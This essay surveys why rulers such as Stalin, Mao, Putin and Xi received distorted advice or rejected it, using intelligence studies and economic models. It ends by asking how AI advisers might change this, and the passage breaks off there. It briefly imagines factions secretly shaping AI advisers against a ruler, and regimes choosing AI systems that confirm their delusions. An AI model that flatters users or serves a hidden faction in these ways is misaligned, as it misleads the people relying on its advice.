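# Rulers who ignored advice against their ideology or interests, and what their record suggests about leaders with AI advisers

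## The question and how to read the historical record

Governments have often continued ruinous policies that people inside government knew were failing. The largest example of the twentieth century is the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's 1958 campaign to industrialise the country quickly. Others come from Soviet biology and the Second World War. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the rulers knew, and about why those who did know failed to act.

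A small episode from the Soviet Union shows most of the difficulty in reading the historical record. On 11 February 1937 Ivan Kraval', the head of the state statistical office, sent Joseph Stalin the first results of a national census. His *Report on the Census* (1937) put the population at 162.0 million, although his office had already published a figure of 165.7 million for the start of 1933. He blamed the gap on the offices that registered births and deaths. He also wrote that "kulak resistance" to collective farming had been fiercest in the farming regions with the worst figures, using the official label for supposedly rich peasants. He did not mention the famine of 1932–33. The government then suppressed the census, and von Geldern recounts in *The Lost Census* that Kraval' was its first victim.

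This could be a failure of information or of the ruler. Stalin received the number, but Kraval' did not give him the reason for it, presumably because he thought it dangerous to write down. Stalin may already have known the reason.

### The path that advice travels

Suppose the harvest fails in one county of a large dictatorship. Someone there has to notice and report it, even though the report may seem to admit their own failure. The report goes to the province and then to the capital, and any official who handles it can inflate the harvest figure or withhold the report. The ruler then has to hear the news among everything else he hears that week, believe it, and want to act on it. He also needs spare grain and officials who will obey him. If any of these steps fails, the county starves, and from a distance it is hard to tell which one failed.

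People who study intelligence agencies use a shorter version of this path. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviews a collection of sixteen cases whose editors, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, sort failures into two types. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service does not detect the threat or does not communicate it. In a Type B failure, the policymaker receives the warning but does not act, whether because they disbelieved it, believed it but did not care, or cared but had no means to respond. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, reportedly gave the first of these reasons: "You warned me, but you did not convince me." His remark places part of the blame on the adviser. Grønning and Stenslie resist this, implying that an intelligence service's duty to persuade has limits. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion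 Attempts*, are closer to Kissinger. They treat the gap between warning and response as a problem of persuasion, and ask why policymakers accept some warnings of foreign conflicts and ignore or disbelieve others.

Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), a much-cited article on intelligence failure, places the usual break late in the path. It argues that the major failures come mainly from leaders' psychology, and much less from analysts missing relevant data. But this literature draws heavily on American cases, above all Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which professional analysts could report bad news without risking their lives. Under a ruler who has statisticians shot, more of the breaks would probably come early.

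Three terms describe these breaks. *Distorted information* means reports that subordinates falsified, softened or withheld before they reached the ruler. *Rejected information* means accurate reports or advice that reached the ruler but that he disbelieved, ignored or punished. *Suppressed information* means accurate findings that the ruler kept from the public or the rest of the government, so that people who might have acted on them never learned of them. One document can fall into more than one category. Kraval' softened the explanation of his number, and Stalin's government then suppressed the number. One kind of break can also lead to another, because an official who sees a colleague disappear over a statistic has reason to distort his own.

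Sometimes advice doesn't reach a ruler because he never asks for it. Paul Pillar, who coordinated the US intelligence agencies' assessments of Iraq from 2000 to 2005, said that the first request for such an assessment from any policymaker in the administration came a year after the invasion (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). Adolf Hitler declared war on the United States in December 1941 without consulting his military. How much a ruler loses by not asking depends on what his advisers could have told him, and in Hitler's case asking would probably not have helped. According to HistoryNet, the navy's leaders had wanted such a war since the summer, and the other services would most likely have deferred to him. When he asked his commanders where the American base at Pearl Harbor was, none of them knew.

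Advice also differs in whether it concerns means or ends. *Advice on means* is about how to reach a goal the ruler already has, such as a warning that a siege will fail or that a quota will empty the granaries. *Advice on ends* is about whether the goal itself is wrong, such as an objection that the war is unjust even if the siege succeeds. The same sentence can be either, depending on who hears it. "The peasants are starving" is advice on means to a ruler who wants the peasants fed and has miscalculated. A ruler who has decided that steel mills are worth some starvation has already allowed for this fact, and only an argument about ends could change his mind. When a leader did nothing after a true report, it is therefore hard to tell whether he disbelieved it or believed it and wanted something else more.

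### Why the question is now asked about AI

AI may give a few people very great power, and those people would also have advisers who are better informed and better at reasoning than any minister has been. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that even a dictator, if advised well enough, would work out what is worth doing and then do it. One reason is that politicians today pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put that outlook into practice. No ruler has had a superintelligent adviser, but many had access to someone who understood the matter at hand better than they did. How they treated those people is some evidence about whether powerful people seek and follow advice they dislike.

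There are three competing views of that evidence. One is that frightened officials misled rulers with good news, and that the rulers would have changed course much sooner if the reports had been honest.

Others hold instead that rulers were told the facts and refused to listen, because the facts threatened an ideology they believed in or an interest they wanted to protect. If so, better information would have made little difference.

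The remaining view is that rulers listen to advice when their own power depends on the results, as in a war they might lose, and stop listening when other people suffer for their mistakes. The same ruler can therefore accept expert advice about weapons and reject it about grain.

Where these views disagree, the evidence can sometimes decide between them. The first question is whether the warning reached the ruler early and plainly enough for a busy man to take it in, because otherwise he did not refuse it. The second is whether the warning was right. Rejecting bad advice is good judgement, and a general's complaint that nobody listened to him does not prove that his plan would have worked. If the warning was both sound and delivered, the next question is why the ruler refused it. He may have thought it false, or true but unimportant, or he may have feared what his rivals would do if he admitted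 it. Some leaders did reverse course, and in those cases it matters whether new facts or a new threat to their position made them do so. The last question is whether AI advice would be different. An AI adviser has no family to protect and no career to lose, but the person it advises may be able to choose what sort of adviser it is.

### Traps in arguing from cases

Disasters leave far more records than warnings that rulers heeded in time, because a famine that was prevented has no survivors to interview and no anniversary. A collection of famous cases of ignored advice will therefore make rulers seem more likely to ignore advice than they were.

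In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how badly such a collection can mislead. She examined a claim then common among scholars of development, that keeping labour weak helps a poor country to grow. Its supporters had studied fast-growing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and had found repressed or tame unions in all of them. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from 1, for free unions and legal strikes, to 4, for unions that the state had banned or wholly controlled, or for severe violence against workers. She then compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the larger set the figure was 7 per cent, and more repression went with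 very slightly slower growth. Governments of slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often. Geddes cautioned that so simple a test could not disprove the claim, but it did show that the five success stories had never supported it.

The same reasoning applies to rulers who jail their critics. A historian who studies only famines may find such a ruler behind each one and conclude that silencing critics causes famine. That may be true, but famines alone can't establish it, because the sample leaves out rulers who silenced their critics and had ordinary harvests. Intelligence studies has the same problem. Proctor notes that Rose McDermott and Uri Bar-Joseph complained in 2017 that the field's case studies dwell on failures and neglect successes. Including cases in which leaders did change course partly corrects for this. It helps more to compare decisions by the same ruler, who followed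 experts on one subject and overruled them on another, because his character and system of rule stay the same. Neither approach provides a random sample of decisions.

Hindsight is a subtler problem. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in 1975 in the experiments described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003). His subjects read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chance of four possible outcomes. Some weren't told the result. Others read a final sentence saying that one of the four had happened, which was false for most of these groups. Among the English-speaking students, those told no result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, subjects who were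 told that an outcome had happened gave it a higher chance than those told no result, and on average its odds roughly doubled.

Readers' beliefs about the outcome also changed how relevant they found the evidence. The passage included a sentence about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. Readers who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. People were largely unaware of these effects. When Fischhoff asked them to answer as though they did not know the outcome, they overestimated what they would have known, and they also overestimated what other people had known at the time.

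Fischhoff quoted Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, on the same effect in the archives: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the event, the signal lies among many others that point elsewhere. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz 2024) draws on Betts to argue that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, and that failures will happen anyway. If so, finding the one memorandum that was right shows rather little unless we also know how many other memoranda the ruler received and how often its author had been wrong before.

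*Born to warn*, from KCSI, an intelligence-studies centre in London, argues that warning of a threat that does not exist can do as much harm as missing a real one, and cites the American warnings about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. This example complicates Pillar's complaint that policymakers failed to consult the intelligence community, because that community was also wrong about the weapons. The same work counts an informed decision to do nothing as a proper response to a warning, so a ruler who weighs a forecast and declines to act on it has not necessarily ignored it.

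This caution matters much more for forecasts than for reports of what has already happened. A general who predicts that an offensive will fail is offering one guess among several. A ruler has less excuse for dismissing an official who reports that people in his county are dying of hunger, because another official can go and check.

Much of what the public knows about rejected advice comes from the people who say they gave it. After 1945, many German generals wrote memoirs claiming that Hitler had rejected their sound advice. Field Marshal von Manstein (1955), in *Erich von Manstein Explains the German Defeat*, attributed the defeat to Hitler's errors and Russian numbers and did not blame the officers. Heinz Guderian, who commanded tanks in France in 1940, blamed Hitler entirely for the order that halted the German advance short of Dunkirk and let the British army escape. But HistoryNet points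 out that Guderian's own war diary shows he asked for a halt so that his units could rest and refit.

Soviet commanders were no more reliable. A reviewer of their memoirs in The New York Review of Books observed that all generals take credit for successful battles and blame failures on other people or on circumstances. The historian Hiroaki Kuromiya (2014), in *Review Essay on Georgy Zhukov. Marshal of Victory*, checked the most celebrated commander's account of his first major command, the 1939 border war with Japan in Mongolia. Marshal Zhukov wrote that he arrived on 5 June, but he was already sending reports from there on 30 May. He never mentioned the chief of staff who had planned the decisive attack. Censors cut other passages before Soviet readers saw the book. Zhukov's distortion of information at the time is more telling than his memoir. His superior had ordered a study of the Red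 Army's weaknesses in the campaign, and by Kuromiya's account Zhukov largely suppressed it and wrote a self-serving report instead. This delayed any examination of those weaknesses until the war against Finland exposed them.

Pillar's account of Iraq deserves some of the same suspicion. He repeated it in an interview with PBS, but that doesn't independently confirm it. Diaries, minutes and letters from the time are better evidence because their writers did not know how things would end, though they may have left things out to suit whoever might read them. Kraval' wrote his report within weeks of the count, for the one reader who mattered, and left out the famine.

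## The view that rulers were misinformed

Kraval' was writing to someone who could have him shot, as were many of the officials who reported to Stalin or Mao. On one view, most of the disasters happened because officials who feared punishment hid the truth from their rulers. During the Great Leap, for example, Chinese officials exaggerated their harvests. If this view is right, an adviser with no fear of punishment would prevent a great deal of harm.

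### The dictator's dilemma

In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Communist ruler of Romania, condemned unrest in the city of Timișoara from a balcony in Bucharest. Party officials had assembled the crowd, and he expected cheers like those he had received in the same square in 1968. People jeered instead, and film shows his shock. He was dead within four days. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) treats him as a victim of the *dictator's dilemma*, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe described in 1998. The more a ruler threatens his subjects, the less they dare to say anything that might displease him, and the less he knows about what they think. Wintrobe concluded that greater power gives a dictator more reason to be afraid.

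The claim about information is hard to dispute, but the conclusion about security does not follow from it. Secret police who frighten people into false praise can also crush a revolt. Gehlbach and colleagues built a model to see which effect is stronger. In it, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular, and both watch a public signal, such as the mood of a crowd. A popular ruler is always cheered, and an unpopular one is more likely to be cheered the more repressive his regime is. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising always keeps him in power, and the burden of doing so is smaller in more repressive regimes. If he does not mobilise, the opposition decides whether to challenge him, and it wins only if he is unpopular.

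Suppose the ruler and the opposition both start out believing there is a 40 per cent chance that the ruler is popular. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler would hear cheers one time in ten, cheering raises that chance to 87 per cent. The opposition believes the crowd and stays at home, so the ruler is safe and has no dilemma. In a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler would hear cheers nine times in ten, cheering raises the chance only to 43 per cent. But if the regime is harsh enough, mobilising takes so little effort that the ruler does it anyway and survives. Rulers are in danger only between these extremes, and only if they were fairly unlikely to be popular to begin with. Mobilising still takes them a lot of effort, so they gamble that the cheers are real, while the opposition gambles that they are not. Ceaușescu took this gamble and was overthrown. Elections with some real competition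 can help such a ruler, because a victory discourages challengers even when they suspect some fraud.

A very repressive ruler can therefore be both ignorant and secure. This weakens Wintrobe's warning to dictators but leaves their subjects worse off, since a ruler who can survive without knowing what people think has little reason to find out.

### Subordinates who agree with the boss

People also distort the truth at work when they have no fear of arrest. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) traced this to the way superiors judge work. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism using a boss who needs to estimate some number and has a rough guess of his own. An employee can find a better estimate by working hard. But if nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's guess.

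An engineer who calculates that a bridge needs 140 tonnes of steel, but suspects that her boss has 100 in mind, might report 120. A rational boss knows that engineers do this and treats agreement with himself as weak evidence. He still cannot recover her figure by adding 20 tonnes, because he does not know how accurately she guessed his opinion. He therefore loses some of what she learned, although she meant no harm and he was not naive. Prendergast showed that a firm may do better to give up performance pay altogether, accepting less effort in return for more honesty.

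This mechanism depends on the boss being unable to check the answer independently. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, replied that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem is in government, where feedback is very weak or missing. He exaggerates, because governments sometimes get strong feedback, such as losing a war. But a ministry that sets grain quotas and also collects the figures on how well they worked is close to the case Prendergast described.

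### Why a ruler might choose a worse adviser

The boss in Prendergast's model wants good information, but a dictator may turn it down because an able adviser is also well placed to betray him. Scholars call this the *loyalty–competence trade-off*. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first model of it in autocracies, published in 2011. That model covered a single episode, and in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026) they add the effects of past repression.

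In each period of the model, there is a probability *q* that the ruler is vulnerable to a challenger. A safe policy requires some sacrifice but always keeps him in power. A risky policy requires none, but he falls if he chooses it while vulnerable. The ruler cannot tell whether he is vulnerable, so he hires an adviser whose signal is right with probability *θ*, which ranges from a half (a coin toss) to one. The adviser may report this signal truthfully, or he may see danger and say that all is safe. If the ruler survives, he pays an honest adviser a wage and punishes a liar. If the challenger wins, the adviser receives a reward that depends on how close he is to the opposition, which the ruler cannot observe.

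An adviser who sees no danger has no reason to lie. One who sees danger has to ask how likely it is that the ruler really is vulnerable, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

*qθ* / (*qθ* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*))

If *q* is 0.2, the probability that an alarm is true is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69, for an able adviser with *θ* = 0.9. For a mediocre one with *θ* = 0.6, it is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or 0.27, so he knows that most of his alarms are false.

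Now add some invented payoffs. Let the wage be 1, the punishment for a failed betrayal 20, and the reward for a successful one also 20. Betrayal is worth 7.7 on average to the able adviser, far more than his wage, so he lies. It would cost the mediocre adviser 9.1 on average, so he tells the truth. More generally, betrayal pays when the reward exceeds

*w* + (*w* + *π*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*)

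where *w* is the wage and *π* the punishment. If possible rewards average 30 wages and large ones are rarer than small ones (an exponential distribution), the ruler's choice looks like this whenever he faces a challenger:

| | Able adviser (*θ* = 0.9) | Mediocre adviser (*θ* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a danger signal is correct | 69% | 27% |
| Reward above which betrayal pays, in wages | 10.3 | 57 |
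| Chance that the ruler loses power | 15% | 10% |
| Chance that the ruler pays for the safe policy | 8% | 37% |

When the ruler has the able adviser, about six in seven of his defeats come from betrayal, while with the mediocre one, about four in five are honest mistakes. The mediocre adviser also raises many false alarms, each of which hurts the ruler, so he prefers that adviser only if losing power would be bad enough. With these figures, defeat would have to hurt him slightly more than six times as much as the safe policy does.

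Repression gives a ruler more reason to avoid able advisers. After each struggle in the model, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. A ruler who has executed rivals can expect no mercy, because a new ruler who spared him would risk being his next victim. He therefore has more to lose if he is overthrown, and he picks a less able adviser. Where winners spare losers, rulers can choose better advisers. Egorov and Sonin point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held the office more than once. But even where such restraint is possible, the model has an outcome in which every winner kills the loser, because a winner who expects to be killed whatever he does gains nothing by showing mercy.

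Egorov and Sonin argue that a council of advisers helps somewhat, because traitors then have to coordinate, so the ruler can risk appointing more able advisers. The pressure to choose mediocre ones remains. In work in progress with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, Gehlbach considers an adviser who might seize power for himself, a case in which the ruler's own ability matters. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man, and Gehlbach's explanation is that he was too incompetent to trust that he would win a contest for power. Kemal Atatürk could rely on the gifted İsmet İnönü because he was gifted himself.

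An able adviser may also keep quiet without wanting the ruler gone. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) describes a hypothetical American ambassador whose political superiors want evidence of corruption in the country where he serves. He suspects that they mean to use it against a domestic rival, and he would rather risk reassignment than tell them what he knows. A less expert ambassador would have less reason to keep quiet, because his superiors would act less boldly on what he told them. A leader may therefore hear more often from weaker advisers, whose information is worth less. Forcing advisers to disclose what they know can backfire, because the able ones may stop gathering information. These problems come from disagreement about what the leader should do, so they would arise even with an adviser who had no fear.

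Egorov and Sonin model a ruler who wants power and a long life and has no ideology. He doesn't enjoy flattery or hate admitting mistakes. They consider only cases in which hiring an adviser is worthwhile, and in those cases the ruler always follows the advice. He may hear lies or honest errors, but he never rejects a true warning. The model therefore shows how rational rulers could become badly misinformed, but it cannot show that real rulers would have listened to the truth, because Egorov and Sonin assume that they would.

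### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Egorov and Sonin apply the theory to Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022. Over a quarter of a century, they write, Putin came to rely more on old personal connections and less on professional officials, and he gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. In their account, weak advisers chosen for loyalty failed to warn him of the likely consequences of the war. They do not suggest that anyone tricked him into it to bring him down. They explain Nicholas II's entry into the First World War in the same way. Applying the theory to decisions about war goes beyond the mathematical model, in which an adviser reports only on whether the ruler is vulnerable, but it is reasonable because a ruler who picks advisers for loyalty has to rely on them for everything else.

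According to Egorov and Sonin, Putin ignored both public and private advice from military and foreign-policy experts before the invasion unless it fully supported the war. This fits their theory badly, because rulers in their model never reject information. They might answer that he had chosen years earlier whom to trust, and that these outsiders no longer counted as advisers. But much of what he needed to know was no secret. Most analysts thought he was bluffing because a real war would do both sides so much harm. If people without access to Russian intelligence could foresee that harm, distorted reports from below are at best part of the explanation.

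Egorov and Sonin cite research that gives the theory some support by finding that autocrats tend to pursue worse policies late in their tenure. Francisco Franco, who brought able economic reformers into Spain's government in 1957, looks like an exception, but he had sharply reduced repression beforehand. However, Egorov and Sonin's own historical examples are nearly all disasters, so they share the weakness that Geddes found in studies of fast-growing economies. The two also concede that someone could have made a case for each of these decisions beforehand.

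Tyler Jost, a political scientist, puts more weight on how governments organise advice. He argues in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (2023) that leaders misjudge less often when their diplomats, soldiers and spies all report to them and have to argue with one another. Many leaders nevertheless avoid such arrangements. According to the China and the World Program's (2024) summary of Jost's book *Bureaucracies at War*, they do so because the institutions that inform a leader best also give officials the means to punish him, a trade-off similar to Egorov and Sonin's.

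### The purge of China's generals

China's president, Xi Jinping, has removed most of his senior military advisers. In 2022 he chose six people to serve under him on the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. By January 2026 he had purged five of them, according to the Lowy Institute. The last two were Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff, and Zhang Youxia, a general whom observers had long considered Xi's closest military ally. The only one left was Zhang Shengmin, whose job is to investigate other officers. Neither he nor Xi has commanded troops, as the Institute for the Study of War notes in *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026).

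The purge has continued since. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) reports that a party meeting in October ratified the expulsion of 16 senior officers, including Zhang Youxia and Liu, and raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's top leadership. The Straits Times reported in September that dozens of second-line officers had filled important posts lower down (*China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026). Five of the commission's seven seats were still empty, and the security scholar James Char did not expect Xi to fill them before the party congress in late 2027.

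Drew Thompson, a former American defence official who had dealt with Zhang Youxia, thinks Xi now gets worse advice. In BusinessWorld's *Fall of top Chinese general stirs US uncertainty about China's military* (2026), he called Zhang the one serving officer who could tell Xi objectively about the army's shortcomings and the human cost of a war. Thompson feared that sycophants would replace him. Before Zhang was purged, Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University, who had studied the biographies of hundreds of Chinese officers, told Robert Delaney of the South China Morning Post that he saw parallels with the generals whom critics blamed for advising Putin badly.

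Tang (2026), in *Zhang Youxia's Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge*, offers another reading of Zhang's fall, inferring from official statements that he disagreed with Xi over training and at times openly resisted his directives. Zhang's timetable for joint exercises did not match Xi's 2027 deadline for being able to invade Taiwan. If Tang is right, Xi heard candid advice and, in January, removed the man who gave it. Future reports will probably be less honest as a result, perhaps for years.

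Others defend the purge or doubt that it will make Xi reckless. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence official, told The Straits Times that removing corrupt officers makes the armed forces more effective. The Lowy Institute argues that the purges will make Xi wary of invading Taiwan. That is plausible if he knows how little his remaining generals can tell him and allows for it, as the boss in Prendergast's model does. Fewer people can almost certainly now contradict Xi safely about the army. Outsiders do not know what those who remain tell him, and no failed war has yet revealed it.

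### What trusted AI advice might have changed

Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, gives the most detailed argument that better advice would help. In the interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris 2024), he imagines the COVID-19 pandemic in a world where governments have AI advisers they have good reason to trust.

Shulman says local officials in Wuhan may have held back bad news because a panic could hurt their careers. They would have learned from an AI adviser what served the country as a whole, and following advice that everyone trusted would have made them hard to blame. Leaders in Beijing would not have had to wait for those officials, because their own AI systems could have pieced together the scattered reports from below and forecast the harm from an uncontrolled outbreak, including the damage to the party's reputation.

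He makes similar claims about the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention delayed testing by botching its own test and blocking everyone else's. AI advisers could have shown the White House what was obstructing testing and how that would affect the president's chances of re-election. They would have recommended spending at least ten times as much on Operation Warp Speed, the programme to mass-produce vaccines before trials had finished. Politicians held back partly because they would look foolish if they paid for a vaccine that failed, and they could have defended themselves by citing the AI's advice.

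The same openness would put pressure on leaders who prefer not to listen. According to the summary published with the interview, an editor will sack a reporter who invents an interview, but a reporter who merely selects convenient facts usually gets away with it because there is no agreed standard for selection. Political misjudgement is currently more like selective reporting. If a long record showed that following AI advice was wise, ignoring it could come to look "more like fabricating your balance sheet" than like an understandable mistake.

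Egorov and Sonin's model helps to show why this could work. If the adviser with *θ* = 0.9 has no hope of reward from the challenger, he never lies, and the ruler's chance of losing power falls from 15 per cent to 2 per cent. That 2 per cent is the share of cases in which the ruler is vulnerable and the adviser honestly misses it. The ruler no longer has to choose between loyalty and competence, but only if nobody else can influence the adviser. A company or faction that secretly shaped an AI system could stand to gain from the ruler's fall, which is what makes a human adviser dangerous. Shulman answers that top leaders can have their systems built, or at least audited, by people on their own side.

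Wiblin objected that politics is about power as well as understanding. An opposition party could ask its own advisers how to slow the vaccine down until after the election. Shulman replied that voters would have advisers too, and that if even 5 per cent of voters acted on an accurate view of who was to blame, politicians' incentives could change. He also stressed that leaders want results because many would lose power without them. In all his examples, the AI adviser succeeds by appealing to this motive. It shows the leader that the right policy also serves the leader's interests, which was often true in a pandemic.

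Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve how well societies understand the world, but he makes an exception for regimes committed to their own delusions. He imagines Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AI systems weaken their users' faith and others strengthen it. The clerics might well choose the systems that strengthen it, for themselves and the public, and become more extreme with each round of advice.

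## The view that rulers were told and refused to listen

Shulman regards rulers like his imagined clerics as exceptions. Others think such rulers are common, and that they usually were told the truth, or could have learned it by asking, but did not want it. Stalin's support for Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, is a familiar example.

### Tuchman's definition of folly

The American historian Barbara Tuchman made the best-known popular case for this view in *The March of Folly* (1984). She defined folly as a government's pursuit of a policy that harms the state or community it governs. She added three conditions, which Strether (2022) quotes in full in *A Review of Barbara Tuchman's "The March of Folly"*. People at the time must have seen that the policy was doing harm, a workable alternative must have been available, and the policy must have belonged to a group and outlasted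 any one political lifetime. Her main examples were the Renaissance popes whose misrule, she argued, provoked the Reformation, the British ministers who lost America, and the American governments that fought in Vietnam. She blamed much of the trouble on "wooden-headedness". In a 1980 essay for Esquire, excerpted on the quotation site WIST (2015), she described this as judging a situation by fixed notions and ignoring any contrary signs.

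Tuchman's condition about groups excludes Stalin and Mao, because she thought misgovernment by a single tyrant "too frequent and too individual to be worth a generalized inquiry". Her cases can therefore show that governments refuse good advice even without a dictator, but they are little evidence of how often dictators do so. Her conditions also don't require that anyone told the ruler, and a policy's harm can be obvious to much of the country without the ruler hearing about it.

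Clement VII, one of Tuchman's popes, was certainly told. When a critic reproved him for putting his worldly power before the welfare of the Church, he answered that otherwise he would have been plundered to his last farthing. Tuchman counts this as folly because she judges the result by the Church's interest, though it may have been shrewd by his own. Clement understood the criticism but wanted something else more, so more information about the Church would not have moved him.

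The historian Gordon Wood, reviewing Tuchman's book in The New York Review of Books, objected that people who persist in a failing policy may reasonably believe they are right. The American revolutionaries received much the same warnings as the British ministers. John Dickinson, who thought the colonies were risking disaster, refused to sign the Declaration of Independence. If the rebels had lost, Wood wrote, a historian could easily have made a case like Tuchman's against them. Kirkus Reviews complained that she had searched her sources for quotations showing that alternatives existed. A blog post from the University of Sydney, *The March of Folly (1984) by Barbara Tuchman*, adds that every policy has opponents and that she offers no way to tell which of them deserved a hearing.

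These objections are good, but a pattern of rejected warnings would be better evidence that a ruler refused to listen than any single warning. A ruler who is honestly uncertain should sometimes be too gloomy and sometimes too hopeful. If for years he believes welcome reports on thin evidence but demands proof of unwelcome ones, his mistakes are not just bad luck.

### Why people deny bad news

Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Intelligent people do it even when their own lives are at stake. *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* (Bénabou, 2015) describes a study of 700 people who each had a parent with the gene for Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disorder that greatly shortens life. As their symptoms worsened, clinicians put their chance of having the disease as high as 99 per cent, but their own estimates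 stayed near 40 per cent on average. A genetic test would have settled the matter, but fewer than 5 per cent took it even at that stage. They seem to have believed their own estimates, because they made the same decisions about retirement, divorce and money as people at no risk. Education does not reliably help. On subjects that touch people's values, such as gun control, those who are better with numbers can be better at explaining evidence away.

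A patient can deny a diagnosis alone, but a government's policy involves many people. Roland Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, had earlier asked when one person's denial encourages another's. *Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) models a group working on a joint project, where each member decides whether to put in effort. They all receive the same news, which is good with probability *q*. Effort is worth *θ*<sub>H</sub> if the news is good and only *θ*<sub>L</sub> if it is bad. A share *α* of each person's result depends on his own effort, and the remaining 1 − *α* depends on everyone else's.

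People enjoy hope and suffer dread while they wait for a result. Someone who hears bad news can accept it and stop working, or he can put it out of his mind and keep working in hope. He cannot fool himself completely, because if he knows that he tends to forget bad news, his memory of good news reassures him less.

What happens next depends on whether work on a bad project does harm. A sports team having a poor season still gains when its players try hard. False optimism among a player's teammates therefore improves his prospects, and he finds the truth easier to bear. But if *θ*<sub>L</sub> is negative, as with a bank that keeps buying worthless loans, colleagues in denial make the future worse. The truth becomes more painful, and each person has more reason to look away. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion". Realism and denial can then each sustain themselves in the same group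 if

(1 − *q*)(*θ*<sub>H</sub> − *θ*<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*<sub>L</sub>)

and if people care about their hopes to a middling degree. The right-hand side is the harm that other people's denial does to each member, which he can avoid thinking about by joining them. The left-hand side is the hope that a habitual denier loses because he can't quite trust his own good news.

Suppose some officials are running a campaign that has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. Effort is worth 1 if it is sound and −1 if it is not. The left-hand side is then 0.1 × 2, or 0.2, so the condition holds once more than a fifth of each official's result depends on his colleagues. Let the share be a half, let effort cost 0.2, and let hope and dread count for 0.6 as much as the result itself. After bad news, each official's total looks like this:

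| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| He accepts the news | 0 | −0.80 |
| He denies it | −0.10 | −0.72 |

Among realists, an official in denial gains 0.6 from hope but loses 0.2 to effort and 0.5 to his own mistaken work, so he does better to face the facts. Among deniers, an official who faces the facts loses 0.5 through his colleagues' work and 0.3 to dread, a total of 0.8. If he joins them, he loses 1.2, but he expects a result of 0.8, and that hope is worth 0.48 to him, so his net loss is 0.72. He therefore joins them, although everyone would have been better off if they had all accepted the news.

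Bénabou extends the model to hierarchies. A leader's illusions harm his subordinates much more than their illusions harm him, so subordinates tend to take their beliefs from the leader. Bénabou remarks that a dictator need not censor constantly, because people will persuade themselves that the regime they have to live with is "not so bad". This complicates the view that frightened officials misled their rulers, because an official may send up a false report that he sincerely believes, having adopted the ruler's own belief.

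The contagion explains courtiers' attitude to bad news better than the ruler's, which in this version of the model depends largely on his temperament. But the model suggests that rulers might be especially prone to denial, because people repress more bad news when their mistakes harm them less, and a ruler still eats well when the harvest fails.

Stronger evidence will not always help either. Sufficiently bad news can end a group's denial, but it can also push a realistic group into denial when its members' fates are closely tied. Those members may then punish anyone who insists on the truth, even though they would have wanted to protect dissenters before any news arrived.

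In 2013 Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief across a whole firm or market. He relied on case studies and official inquiries, such as those into NASA's two space shuttle disasters, and on a few suggestive facts about finance. At the peak of the American housing bubble, managers who packaged mortgages for investors were more likely to buy a house than property lawyers were. They were risking their own money, so they were probably not just lying to their customers.

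Optimism can also spread when people misread each other's bets. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (2009) reports two experiments in which people bet heavily on outcomes they wanted, and other traders took those bets as a sign of good private information. Nobody makes that mistake in Bénabou's model, because everyone has the same information. An independent adviser could tell the traders that the confident bettor knows nothing special, and they would presumably be grateful, but someone who is avoiding dread does not want to be told the truth.

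### Advice that the aim is wrong

Bénabou's officials would stop the campaign if they accepted the facts. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider people who may need to change their aims as well as their beliefs. They ask whether superintelligent advice would lead powerful people to discover what is best and do it.

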